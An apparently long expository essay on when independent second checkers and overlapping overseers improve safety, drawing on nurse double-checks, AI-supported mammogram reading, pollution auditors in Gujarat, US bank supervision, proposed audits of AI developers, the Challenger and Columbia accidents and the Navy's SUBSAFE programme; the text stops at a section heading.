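*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which a hospital's error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, a reduction of 29 per cent. By comparison, a second pump reviewer working independently would cut missed hazards by 80 per cent. If a double check took as long in that hospital as in the children's wards, nurses would spend about 124 hours on double checks for each error they prevented. That much time may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill but wasteful for a mild painkiller.

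In a randomised trial with simulated medicines, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), independent double checks improved error detection among experienced nurses but not among those early in their careers. The double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. Independence only prevents the second nurse from copying a mistake, and that nurse must still know enough to recognise one.

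Emergencies make checks harder still. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers observed 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the two nurses did check the incorrect step but did not notice that it was wrong.

Shirking explains only part of this record. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skip double checks because someone interrupts them, no second nurse is free or the medicine seems harmless. Nurses may also expect the other checker to take responsibility, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Every form in a hospital can therefore have two signatures that reflect only one person's judgment.

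### Two readers for each mammogram

Double checks have a better chance of working in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and they or a colleague settle any disagreement. Both readers see the same image, and neither has to hurry to treat a patient. Here, a missed hazard is an overlooked cancer, and a false stop is a healthy woman called back for more tests.

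The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the AI-supported group needed 44 per cent fewer readings. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.0 in the double-reading group, with nearly the same share of false alarms.

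Finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. If every interval cancer counts as a miss, screening missed 19.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 26.2 per cent without it.

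These results show that a second human reader is not always the best second check, but they don't show why. The software may detect different things from a radiologist, which would leave fewer cancers that both miss, as in Littlewood and Miller's model of different methods. It also directed the second radiologist to the riskiest images. But the radiologists could see the software's score, so their checks were not independent of it. A low score might make a radiologist look less carefully, and if she then misses a cancer, no second radiologist will look at the image.

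### Two signatures and a bribe

Banks and governments often require two people to approve a payment or a contract, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. This serial approval should make bribery harder.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Schikora tested the principle with a game in which participants could take bribes at other people's expense. Participants who had to decide in pairs behaved corruptly more often than those who decided alone. Partners exchanged messages before choosing, and they tended to be swayed more by arguments for making money than by concern for the people who would lose.

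The pairs in this experiment talked freely and both profited from the bribe, so they had every reason to agree. That is some distance from an office where the second official works in another department, has never met the first and could report him. The result is a warning about two signatories who know each other well and share the gains. Indira Gandhi's killers would have satisfied a two-person rule. (The next section discusses checkers, such as auditors, whose income depends on the people they check.)

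### Many eyes on an aircraft carrier

The most favourable evidence on mutual checking comes from US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets land on a short, moving deck crowded with aircraft, fuel and weapons. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied these ships at sea and described them in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Officers beside the landing area watch each approach, others watch from the tower, and the crew below set the arresting cables for the aircraft's weight. They talk almost constantly over shared channels and repeat settings aloud, so that anyone listening can notice a mistake. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations if he sees a danger, and his superiors won't punish him if he is wrong.

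In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Consolini added that authority on these ships shifts with the pace of work. In quiet periods the crew follow the strict formal hierarchy. When many aircraft are landing, the structure becomes much closer to a lattice, and decisions move to the people with the most relevant skill, who may be quite junior. In an emergency the crew switch to roles they have rehearsed.

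Rochlin and his colleagues considered redundancy a key part of this success, and Downer notes that they disparaged "mechanistic management models" that would remove it to save money. But they chose to study organisations already known for their reliability. Without a comparable ship with fewer watchers, it's hard to say how much of the safety came from the overlap and how much from constant training or good equipment.

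### When a second checker helps

Carrier crews and nurses both know that others are checking, so the difference between them seems to lie in what each person has to do. The officer who watches the approach and the sailor who sets the cables have different tasks that partly overlap, and each is answerable for his own, whereas two nurses reading the same label share one task. Airlines divide work in a similar way on twin-engined aircraft that cross wide oceans. When both engines need the same maintenance job, a different person must do it on each, so that one person's mistake cannot disable both. Downer describes a three-engined airliner that lacked this safeguard, where the same staff serviced all the engines and refitted the oil lines on each without the seals that prevent leaks.

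Carrier crews also find out quickly whether they were right, because each landing lasts seconds and everybody sees how it ends. A nuclear guard may work for decades without an attack, and Downer observes that watching a stable system for very rare failures requires an unrealistic tolerance for boredom. Mock attacks give guards some of the practice they otherwise lack.

People also need time to check and permission to object. Navy navigation teams keep each member's workload light enough that members can monitor and help one another, while nurses often have to find a second checker in the middle of other work. A sailor who stops a landing can expect his superiors' support, but a junior nurse may not feel free to question a senior one. Where time is short, hospitals can at least reserve the second check for dangerous medicines, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. The Swedish trial similarly reserved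 its second radiologist for the riskiest images.

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The pump company resembles the hospital more than the carrier, because most of its designs are safe and a missed fault may not appear until months after release. If it hires a second software examiner, it should have her run her own tests and write down her verdict before she reads her colleague's report.

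## Who appoints, pays and can overrule the checkers

Even if the second software examiner runs her own tests and writes down her verdict first, she may agree with her colleague for a bad reason. If both examiners work for the head of product development, who is behind schedule and sets their bonuses, they have the same motive to approve the pump.

Each examiner can veto a design and misses 20 per cent of hazardous designs when judging freely. On one hazardous design in ten, the head of development presses so hard that anyone who answers to him signs. One examiner who answers to him therefore misses 28 per cent, and two miss 13.6 per cent (the 10 per cent he forces through, plus 4 per cent of the rest). If the two examiners answer to different superiors, who each press on one hazardous design in ten independently of the other, the pair misses 7.8 per cent. The gap is wider if superiors press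 on half of all hazardous designs. One examiner then misses 60 per cent, and adding a second under the same superior reduces this only to 52 per cent, while adding one under a separate superior reduces it to 36 per cent.

Using different test methods helps against shared technical errors but not against pressure from the head of development. He can pressure an electronics examiner with her own equipment as easily as a man who reads logs. He is most likely to do this for designs that would be expensive to delay. He doesn't have to threaten anyone if he can appoint checkers who think as he does or overrule checkers afterwards.

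Some governments have given the second checker a different superior. Blanken and Lepore explain that in the early Soviet army, an officer's order was valid only if a political commissar countersigned it. The commissar answered to the Communist Party, so a disloyal general could not silence him. The arrangement also weakened competent officers, and the Soviet leadership never settled how much professional efficiency to give up for political control, even during the German invasion.

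### Rival agencies

A superior can also set two agencies to work on the same task and compare the results. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor studied this in American cities in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980) and developed the argument in his book *Parallel Systems* (1985). Like Landau, he challenged the belief that duplication in government is wasteful. He found that when rival bodies planned a transit system, their arguments made a predetermined conclusion less likely. No participant had foreseen the final design. But the rivalry also made planning too personal, and Bendor suggested rules of due process to contain it.

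His case for reliability requires only partial independence, since a second agency helps as long as it sometimes succeeds where the first fails. Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake* describes an example from the San Francisco Bay Area. After the 1989 earthquake, commuters who normally drove over the Bay Bridge could use other bridges or the underwater rail tube, which had a great deal of unused capacity. This is evidence about spare transport, though, and staff at a second agency can choose how hard to work.

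Competition is most useful to a superior who cannot judge the work directly. The US government founded the Lawrence Livermore laboratory to compete with Los Alamos in nuclear weapons research. When the Navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, the Los Alamos representatives said it was impossible, but Edward Teller promised that Livermore would deliver it in five years. A submarine fired the finished weapon in a test in May 1962. Political leaders could see that Livermore had produced a warhead, even though they could not have assessed the physics.

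Duplication does not always have such a purpose. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, and a general said the two were about as alike as a Ford and a Chevrolet. Blanken and Lepore consider these programmes wasteful, and attribute the waste to each service's wish to expand and its superiors' limited information.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies whose aims may differ from those of the political superior who decides how many agencies to use. Each agency chooses its policy or how much effort to make. In this model, duplication can help when the agencies do not share the superior's aims, because a reluctant agency that has a task to itself can stall by doing nothing, and a second agency makes stalling harder. Duplication helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the superior wants, because the agencies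 may then leave the work to each other, and several can do worse than one. The superior may also not need a second agency if she can take the task away from the first.

A simpler example shows how well-meaning checkers can do worse together. Suppose a test takes three hours and always reveals the pump's fault, and each examiner would give up to ten hours of his own time to have the fault found, whoever finds it. An examiner working alone always runs the test. If two examiners cannot see what the other is doing, each would prefer the other to run it, and they reach a balance when each runs it 70 per cent of the time. The colleague then skips the test 30 per cent of the time, so running it is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours, the same as the time it takes. The chance that nobody runs the test is 9 per cent with two examiners and 16 per cent with three.

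This result depends on the examiners caring only about whether someone finds the fault. The problem disappears if the company pays a bonus to whoever finds it, or names one examiner as responsible for the test. An examiner who wants the pump released even if it is faulty is a different problem, because he won't run the test even when he is the only examiner.

The overseer's powers also affect what the people below work on. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, analysed an overseer who can only veto an agency's new regulations and can see only some of the agency's effort. Such oversight can improve regulations, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. At the pump company, examiners who face a director with only a veto might spend time improving the written report when they should be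 running the pump on a dying battery.

### Who pays the pollution auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factory normally chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants, and randomly assigned about half to a reformed system for two years. The reform had four parts:

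- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Factories under the usual system reported paying about 24,000, less than a proper audit of most of them would cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
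- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The researchers also had the engineers repeat some readings at factories under the usual system. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of these factories above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. The false reports clustered just below the limit, which let factories pass without suspiciously low readings.

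| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants the researchers compared, auditors under the usual system falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings, and the reform cut this by about 80 per cent. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more truthfully about the factories in the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

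The factories then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly by reducing water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This makes sense because honest audits exposed only the worst polluters to a serious risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of its actions against readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of those against readings up to one and a half times the limit.

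Gujarat already had rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. These rules did not change who chose and paid the auditor, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

The trial cannot show which part of the reform had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced it as a package. But reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this part had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

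The result supports central control over who checks, combined with a second measurement on a small sample that auditors cannot predict. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period. It also took place under a regulator willing to cut off a factory's electricity, and more truthful reports may change nothing where nobody acts on them.

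### Central auditors and village meetings

The strongest field result for central audit comes from Indonesia. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java that were about to build gravel roads with public money. In each village a local team bought the materials and hired the workers, then explained its spending at public meetings. Government auditors would normally have visited about 4 per cent of the projects. Olken told 283 randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly come.

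He also randomly chose villages for a grassroots check. In about a third of the 608, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings. In another third, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form, which villagers could return to a sealed box. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with the village's accounts. They built four short test roads to learn how much sand and rock is normally lost without theft.

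Making an audit certain reduced missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. Many people considered the audit agency corrupt, so the result is evidence against the common objection that more auditors only means more people to bribe. But the auditors seldom found proof of theft and mostly found procedural problems, which may explain why nearly a fifth of the money still went missing. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, perhaps as a substitute for stealing.

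The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, but neither they nor the comment forms measurably reduced missing money overall. One reason is that the village check was not very independent of the people it was supposed to check. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally issues them. A typical meeting drew 30 to 50 people, mostly from the local elite, out of about 2,500 adults. The comment forms did reduce missing money when schools distributed all of them without the village government's involvement.

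Villagers also watched what affected them personally. The invitations substantially reduced missing wages, which workers had good reason to watch for, but had no effect on missing materials, even though materials made up about three quarters of spending. Everyone gains from a road with enough gravel, so each villager can leave it to others to check the materials.

A later analysis of the same experiment is more favourable to the village check. In the working paper *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) separated the villages by whether they also expected an audit. Village participation had a large effect where there was no audit and no effect where there was one. They conclude that citizens may stop making an effort when they know that a credible official check is coming. The official audit and the village meeting were thus partly substitutes. This finding comes from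 splitting the experiment into smaller groups afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the main result on audits.

Olken's finding applies best to work that leaves a physical trace, such as a road that engineers can dig up. Prosecution was rare, and officials had more reason to fear disgrace at the open village meetings where auditors read their reports aloud. The finding therefore doesn't show that a central auditor can work without local people.

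### Two governments examine the same bank

The best field evidence for overlap comes from American banking. A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. At many of these banks, the two supervisors take turns examining the bank on a schedule it cannot choose. They apply the same rules and use the same rating scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest).

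*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to compare federal and state supervisors at the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital and lower profits. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and banks repaid less of their government assistance.

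State and federal examiners seemed to give different weight to the local economy, and differences in resources explained some of the gap between them. The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient out of self-interest, such as hope of a job at a bank. A state supervisor may hesitate to make a bank cut its lending during a local recession, even if nobody has tried to influence him. This is a mild form of capture, in which an overseer comes to share the concerns of those he oversees.

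The second supervisor limited the damage from the first one's leniency, since no bank in the rotation faced only its home state's examiners. The overlap also exposed the leniency, because both supervisors rated the same banks by the same rules. But the study did not compare banks that had two supervisors with banks that had one, so its results could equally support sending federal examiners every time. Tougher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, although the link between state leniency and bank failures suggests that the federal ratings were. The lesson applies best in fields where two bodies with different loyalties can use a single set of standards.

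### Objections to overlapping overseers

Overseers who share a task may shirk, and each can then blame the others. The banking rotation reduces this risk by making one named supervisor responsible for each examination. The reform in Gujarat did the same by assigning one auditor to each factory and having the engineers repeat only some of the readings. Both designs keep a second check without having two bodies do the same job at the same time.

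They also limit the burden on the people under review. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* that contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships faced higher compliance costs where bureaucratic redundancy was greater. Rotation spares a bank from two full examinations at once, but the bank's rating can change because of whose turn it is to examine it, which makes it harder for the bank to know what it must fix.

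Overlap can also let a company shop for the most lenient overseer. Suppose a strict examiner misses 10 per cent of hazards and a lenient one misses 30 per cent. If the pump company can choose, it will pick the lenient examiner, and 30 per cent of hazards will get through. Random assignment reduces this to 20 per cent. If both examine every pump and either can stop it, only 3 per cent get through, assuming independent errors. Shopping is therefore a problem when one approval is enough and the company chooses the examiner, but not when both examiners must approve.

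Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, made such a choice in 2007, when it moved its bank from the national bank regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office had a reputation for leniency and got its funding from fees charged to the firms it supervised. Congress voted to abolish it in 2010. The fixed rotation for state banks is a less drastic remedy for the same weakness, because a bank cannot pick its next examiner, although it can still apply to change its charter.

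Shopping for a lenient checker is harder to stop in markets where the client pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had urged that requirement. These companies still hire their own auditors.

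A powerful organisation may also put pressure on whichever of several overseers is weakest, which, like bribery, does most harm when one approval is enough. The field experiments tried several protections. In Java, villagers commented anonymously, and the forms worked once they no longer passed through local officials. In Gujarat, auditors no longer depended on the factory for their fee or their next contract, and an auditor who gave in risked exposure by an engineer's unannounced visit. Neither experiment protected a reviewer who works inside the organisation she checks, as some of the people who certify aircraft do. (A later section covers them.)

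### External audits of AI developers

The same questions apply to the external audits that governments are now setting up for AI developers. Illinois, for example, enacted SB 315 in July 2026, with audits to begin in 2028. Letting developers choose and pay their own auditors would repeat the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat, and requiring auditors to be independent may not be enough to correct it. A state could instead assign auditors, pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests without warning. Reassigning auditors every year could be wasteful, because they may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who face the same difficulty. Because few firms can do the work, auditors and developers may also come to depend on each other,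 no matter who makes the assignments. Somebody other than the developer must also be able to act on a bad report, for example by fining the company or halting a release. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator that read the audits could cut off their electricity.

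## Safety oversight in spaceflight and submarines

A contractor's engineers can face the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, because the customer whose plans they may have to stop also pays their employer. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, advised against launching Challenger in the cold expected the next morning. Their managers overruled them. A booster joint leaked, and an explosion destroyed the shuttle 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

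### How the warning about Challenger stopped

NASA reviewed each shuttle launch at four levels, from IV at the bottom to I at the top. Contractors certified their own equipment in writing at Level IV, and project managers at NASA's field centres reviewed it at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, was at Level I. Each level had to approve the launch, so on paper this was serial approval within a hierarchy.

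Engineers had worried about the booster joints for years. In December 1982, NASA classed the joints' rubber O-rings as parts that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if they failed. In July 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on further launches because of damage to a seal. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger before its last flight.

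Thiokol's staff raised the problem of the cold in a conference call at 5:45 p.m. the day before the launch. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought they were asking for a delay and advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz later confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to.

At a second conference that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

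Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke up.

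Hardy's remark meant that Thiokol still held a veto when it left the call. The Commission concluded that the company gave up that veto at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

The burden of proof had also shifted. Lund testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its rocket was ready, but that evening the company found itself trying to prove that it was not. An engineer who put the chance of a joint failure at 10 per cent could stop a launch that needed proof of 99 per cent safety, but he could not justify a delay if he had to prove that the joint would probably fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that the joints would fail, because five of them held.

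| Person | Position | What he knew before the launch | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan McDonald | Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site | The engineers' objections | Kept arguing for a delay with Mulloy and Reinartz |
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Level III | Thiokol's first recommendation and its reversal | Telephoned Aldrich that night about the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings |
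| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | That some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F | Spoke to Aldrich and Moore before the launch, but did not mention it |
| Aldrich | Level II | Nothing of Thiokol's objections | Let the launch proceed |
| Moore | Level I | Nothing of Thiokol's objections | Let the launch proceed |

Mulloy considered the matter a Level III issue that his level had resolved. Lucas said that he had never reported to Aldrich and that doing so was "not the reporting channel". Either man could have passed the warning further by telephone, but each had a reason under the hierarchy's rules not to.

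Aldrich, the programme manager, told the Commission about several other routes for such news, all of which had failed. Headquarters and Marshall had discussed the joints directly in the summer of 1985, without involving his office, and money for new test casings also passed directly between them. Each project was supposed to log flight anomalies and send them to Level II, but the booster project had decided that O-ring erosion was not an anomaly, so it logged nothing. The extra links therefore bypassed him, and the route designed to reach him depended on the judgment of the project under review.

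### Heimann's and Vaughan's explanations

Landau's theory of redundancy was mostly about keeping a process running when parts of it fail. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended it to cover both missed hazards (launching when the agency should wait) and false stops (waiting when it could safely launch), and used it to study NASA before and after the accident. The first thing to ask about any structure is which of these errors it guards against.

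NASA's four levels of review gave less protection against missed hazards than their number suggests, because the upper levels reviewed what the lower levels had written. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of paper from the readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight. If each level had been as good as one of the pump company's reviewers and had erred independently, the four together would have missed only 0.16 per cent of hazards, but would also have blocked 34 per cent of safe launches. If the contractor leaves a hazard out and the other three levels see only the contractor's account, the miss rate is still 20 per cent, the rate for a single reviewer.

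Vague answers weakened the vetoes further, since an unclear answer has the same effect as approval when only a clear refusal stops a launch. Rockwell, another contractor, was worried about ice on the launch pad but did not make its position clear. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* quotes the Commission's chairman, William Rogers, complaining that many people had in effect voted "maybe". He wanted everyone to take a stand on the record.

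The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes a problem that more vetoes would not fix. She says reviewers at every level had come to accept the damage to the O-rings as normal. The shuttle was experimental, and something unexpected happened on every flight. After a flight with erosion there was often one with little or none, so engineers believed they had understood the problem. When erosion became frequent, they took this as a sign that the rocket was behaving as predicted. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Passages from her 1996 book, reproduced in *From Diana Vaughan's book*, add that a "belief in redundancy" became the dominant ideology of the engineers and managers responsible for the joint.

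The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had carried a 12 per cent chance of disaster, the programme would have had about a one in twenty chance of completing all 24 safely.

Vaughan also describes what she calls structural secrecy. The readiness review was formal, adversarial and open to everyone, but senior officials depended on the project groups for their engineering analysis. Each time a group judged the erosion acceptable, the next level started from that conclusion, and the review ratified it. The belief that the erosion was acceptable was therefore a common cause of failure that four levels of approval could not correct.

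Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, while the Commission stresses how much Aldrich and Moore did not know. The two accounts can be reconciled because senior officials had heard of the erosion but not how serious it was. It had come up in earlier readiness reviews, at first with figures and some concern, and later as one more instance that was not worrying.

Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch better than it fits the final night, when Thiokol's engineers did not accept the risk. It mattered that night that the disagreement stopped at Level III. The launch director and Lucas both testified after the accident that they would have objected if they had known more, but at the time either man might have deferred to Marshall's experts. Slater and Pomeroy (2024), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, warn against explaining the accident by any single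 cause, including the normalization of deviance, and map how decisions passed between NASA and its contractors.

### Columbia and the call for a technical authority

Among many changes after Challenger, NASA added reviewers. Engineers, who had taken part only in the lower readiness reviews, could now attend all of them, and astronauts joined the final review and signed the approval to launch. The Commission had also asked for a harder change, a headquarters safety office with its own money and direct authority over every safety body in the agency. NASA created the office, but each field centre kept its own safety organisation, which answered to the centre's director and got its money from the activities it oversaw.

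On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) records that Columbia's last flight was the programme's 113th mission. By then, 87 flights had returned safely since Challenger.

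According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the shuttle programme's safety staff failed to assess anomalies adequately. They often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. Vaughan attributes this partly to budget cuts, which had reduced their numbers and moved much of their work to contractors, and partly to their inability to run their own tests to challenge an engineering group's conclusion. NASA also had an outside safety panel, which was independent but inspected only occasionally.

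During Columbia's flight, engineers wanted pictures of the wing, and managers blocked their requests. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, told a Senate hearing in May 2003 that another government agency had agreed to supply images whenever NASA asked, but that NASA had to state how urgent the request was (SpaceRef, *Transcript (Part 2): Hearing on the Space Shuttle Columbia Investigation*, 2003). The engineers could therefore get this second source of evidence only if managers who did not share their concern asked for it.

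The Board called for an independent technical authority that would have the final word on technical matters, be funded directly by headquarters, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Congressman Sherwood Boehlert noted in *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges* that the Challenger commission and a later panel had recommended something similar. Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, argued that good leaders were not enough. SpaceNews quotes him as saying that cost and schedule pressures would return within a year or 18 months, and that NASA needed a process that would bring up problems without top managers having to step in.

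NASA began designing a new safety centre before the Board published its report, then learned that the Board had a different authority in mind and started work on that separately. Some people inside the agency objected that the new authority did not fit their view of where accountability should lie. The objection has some force, because a programme manager who does not control the technical decisions can reasonably deny responsibility for them. Vaughan wrote while NASA was still setting up the authority, so her account cannot show whether it worked.

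Vaughan worked on the Board's staff as a researcher and writer. The Board's report explains both accidents in her terms, so its agreement with her book on Challenger is not independent confirmation. She also warns that people looking back overlook the accidents that NASA's changes after Challenger may have prevented.

### The Navy's submarine safety programme

Congress looked for a better model in the US Navy. On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave a House committee the Navy's best explanation. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, but only to the extent that this did not delay the ship, and found that 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate,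 more than 400 joints across the submarine would have been substandard. One or more probably burst, and seawater shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine to the surface.

The Navy created the SUBSAFE programme less than two months later. It covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what brings the submarine back up if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan describes three offices that are organisationally independent of one another:

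- The programme manager runs the construction or overhaul and is responsible for its cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the engineering standards. Each field has a named expert who makes the technical decisions, answers for them, and must approve any exception.
- The safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does work under it.

When a submarine is ready, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem. The official must also hear dissenting opinions. Another review follows the sea trials, before the submarine may operate without restrictions.

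SUBSAFE reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced. It requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records, test results and the signature of the person who did the work. Without it, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work was. By that standard, Boisjoly's lack of data on cold O-rings would have been a reason to delay the launch.

The Navy also audits those who oversee safety. Some audits examine a sample of the work on one submarine, and others examine an organisation, including the headquarters that runs SUBSAFE. Every year the staff hear a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

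These precautions did not prevent a decline. By the mid-1980s, audits were finding discrepancies and certified parts were failing. A senior review, which became more urgent after Challenger, found that past success had encouraged complacency. People had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. This decline looks much like the one Vaughan describes at NASA, but the Navy found it before losing a certified submarine.

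### What the loss record shows

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, or one every three years. From then until Sullivan's testimony in 2003 it lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968, with 99 men. It lost no submarine certified under SUBSAFE in that time. The Scorpion had not been certified, and Sullivan says the evidence points to a cause that the programme would not have prevented.

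At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen submarines in those forty years, so chance is a poor explanation for the improvement. But the record is still consistent with a wide range of loss rates. If one certified submarine were lost every thirteen years on average, there would be about a one in twenty chance of forty years without a loss. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the Navy had few certified submarines at first.

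The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. The sixteen earlier losses include every non-combat cause, while SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery. Designs, materials and training changed over the same decades, and there was no comparable fleet without the programme. The dates also complicate the case for separate authorities. The Navy made the safety office an independent organisation only in 1985, after 22 years without losing a certified submarine. The office's independence cannot explain that record, although the audits, which began in 1963, might. The office's clearest contribution was helping to uncover the complacency of the 1980s.

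Sullivan was an officer of the organisation he described, and his testimony gives no figures for false stops. Three offices with vetoes must sometimes delay a sound submarine, but the published record does not show how often this happens or how much it costs.

### Leveson's case for control from above

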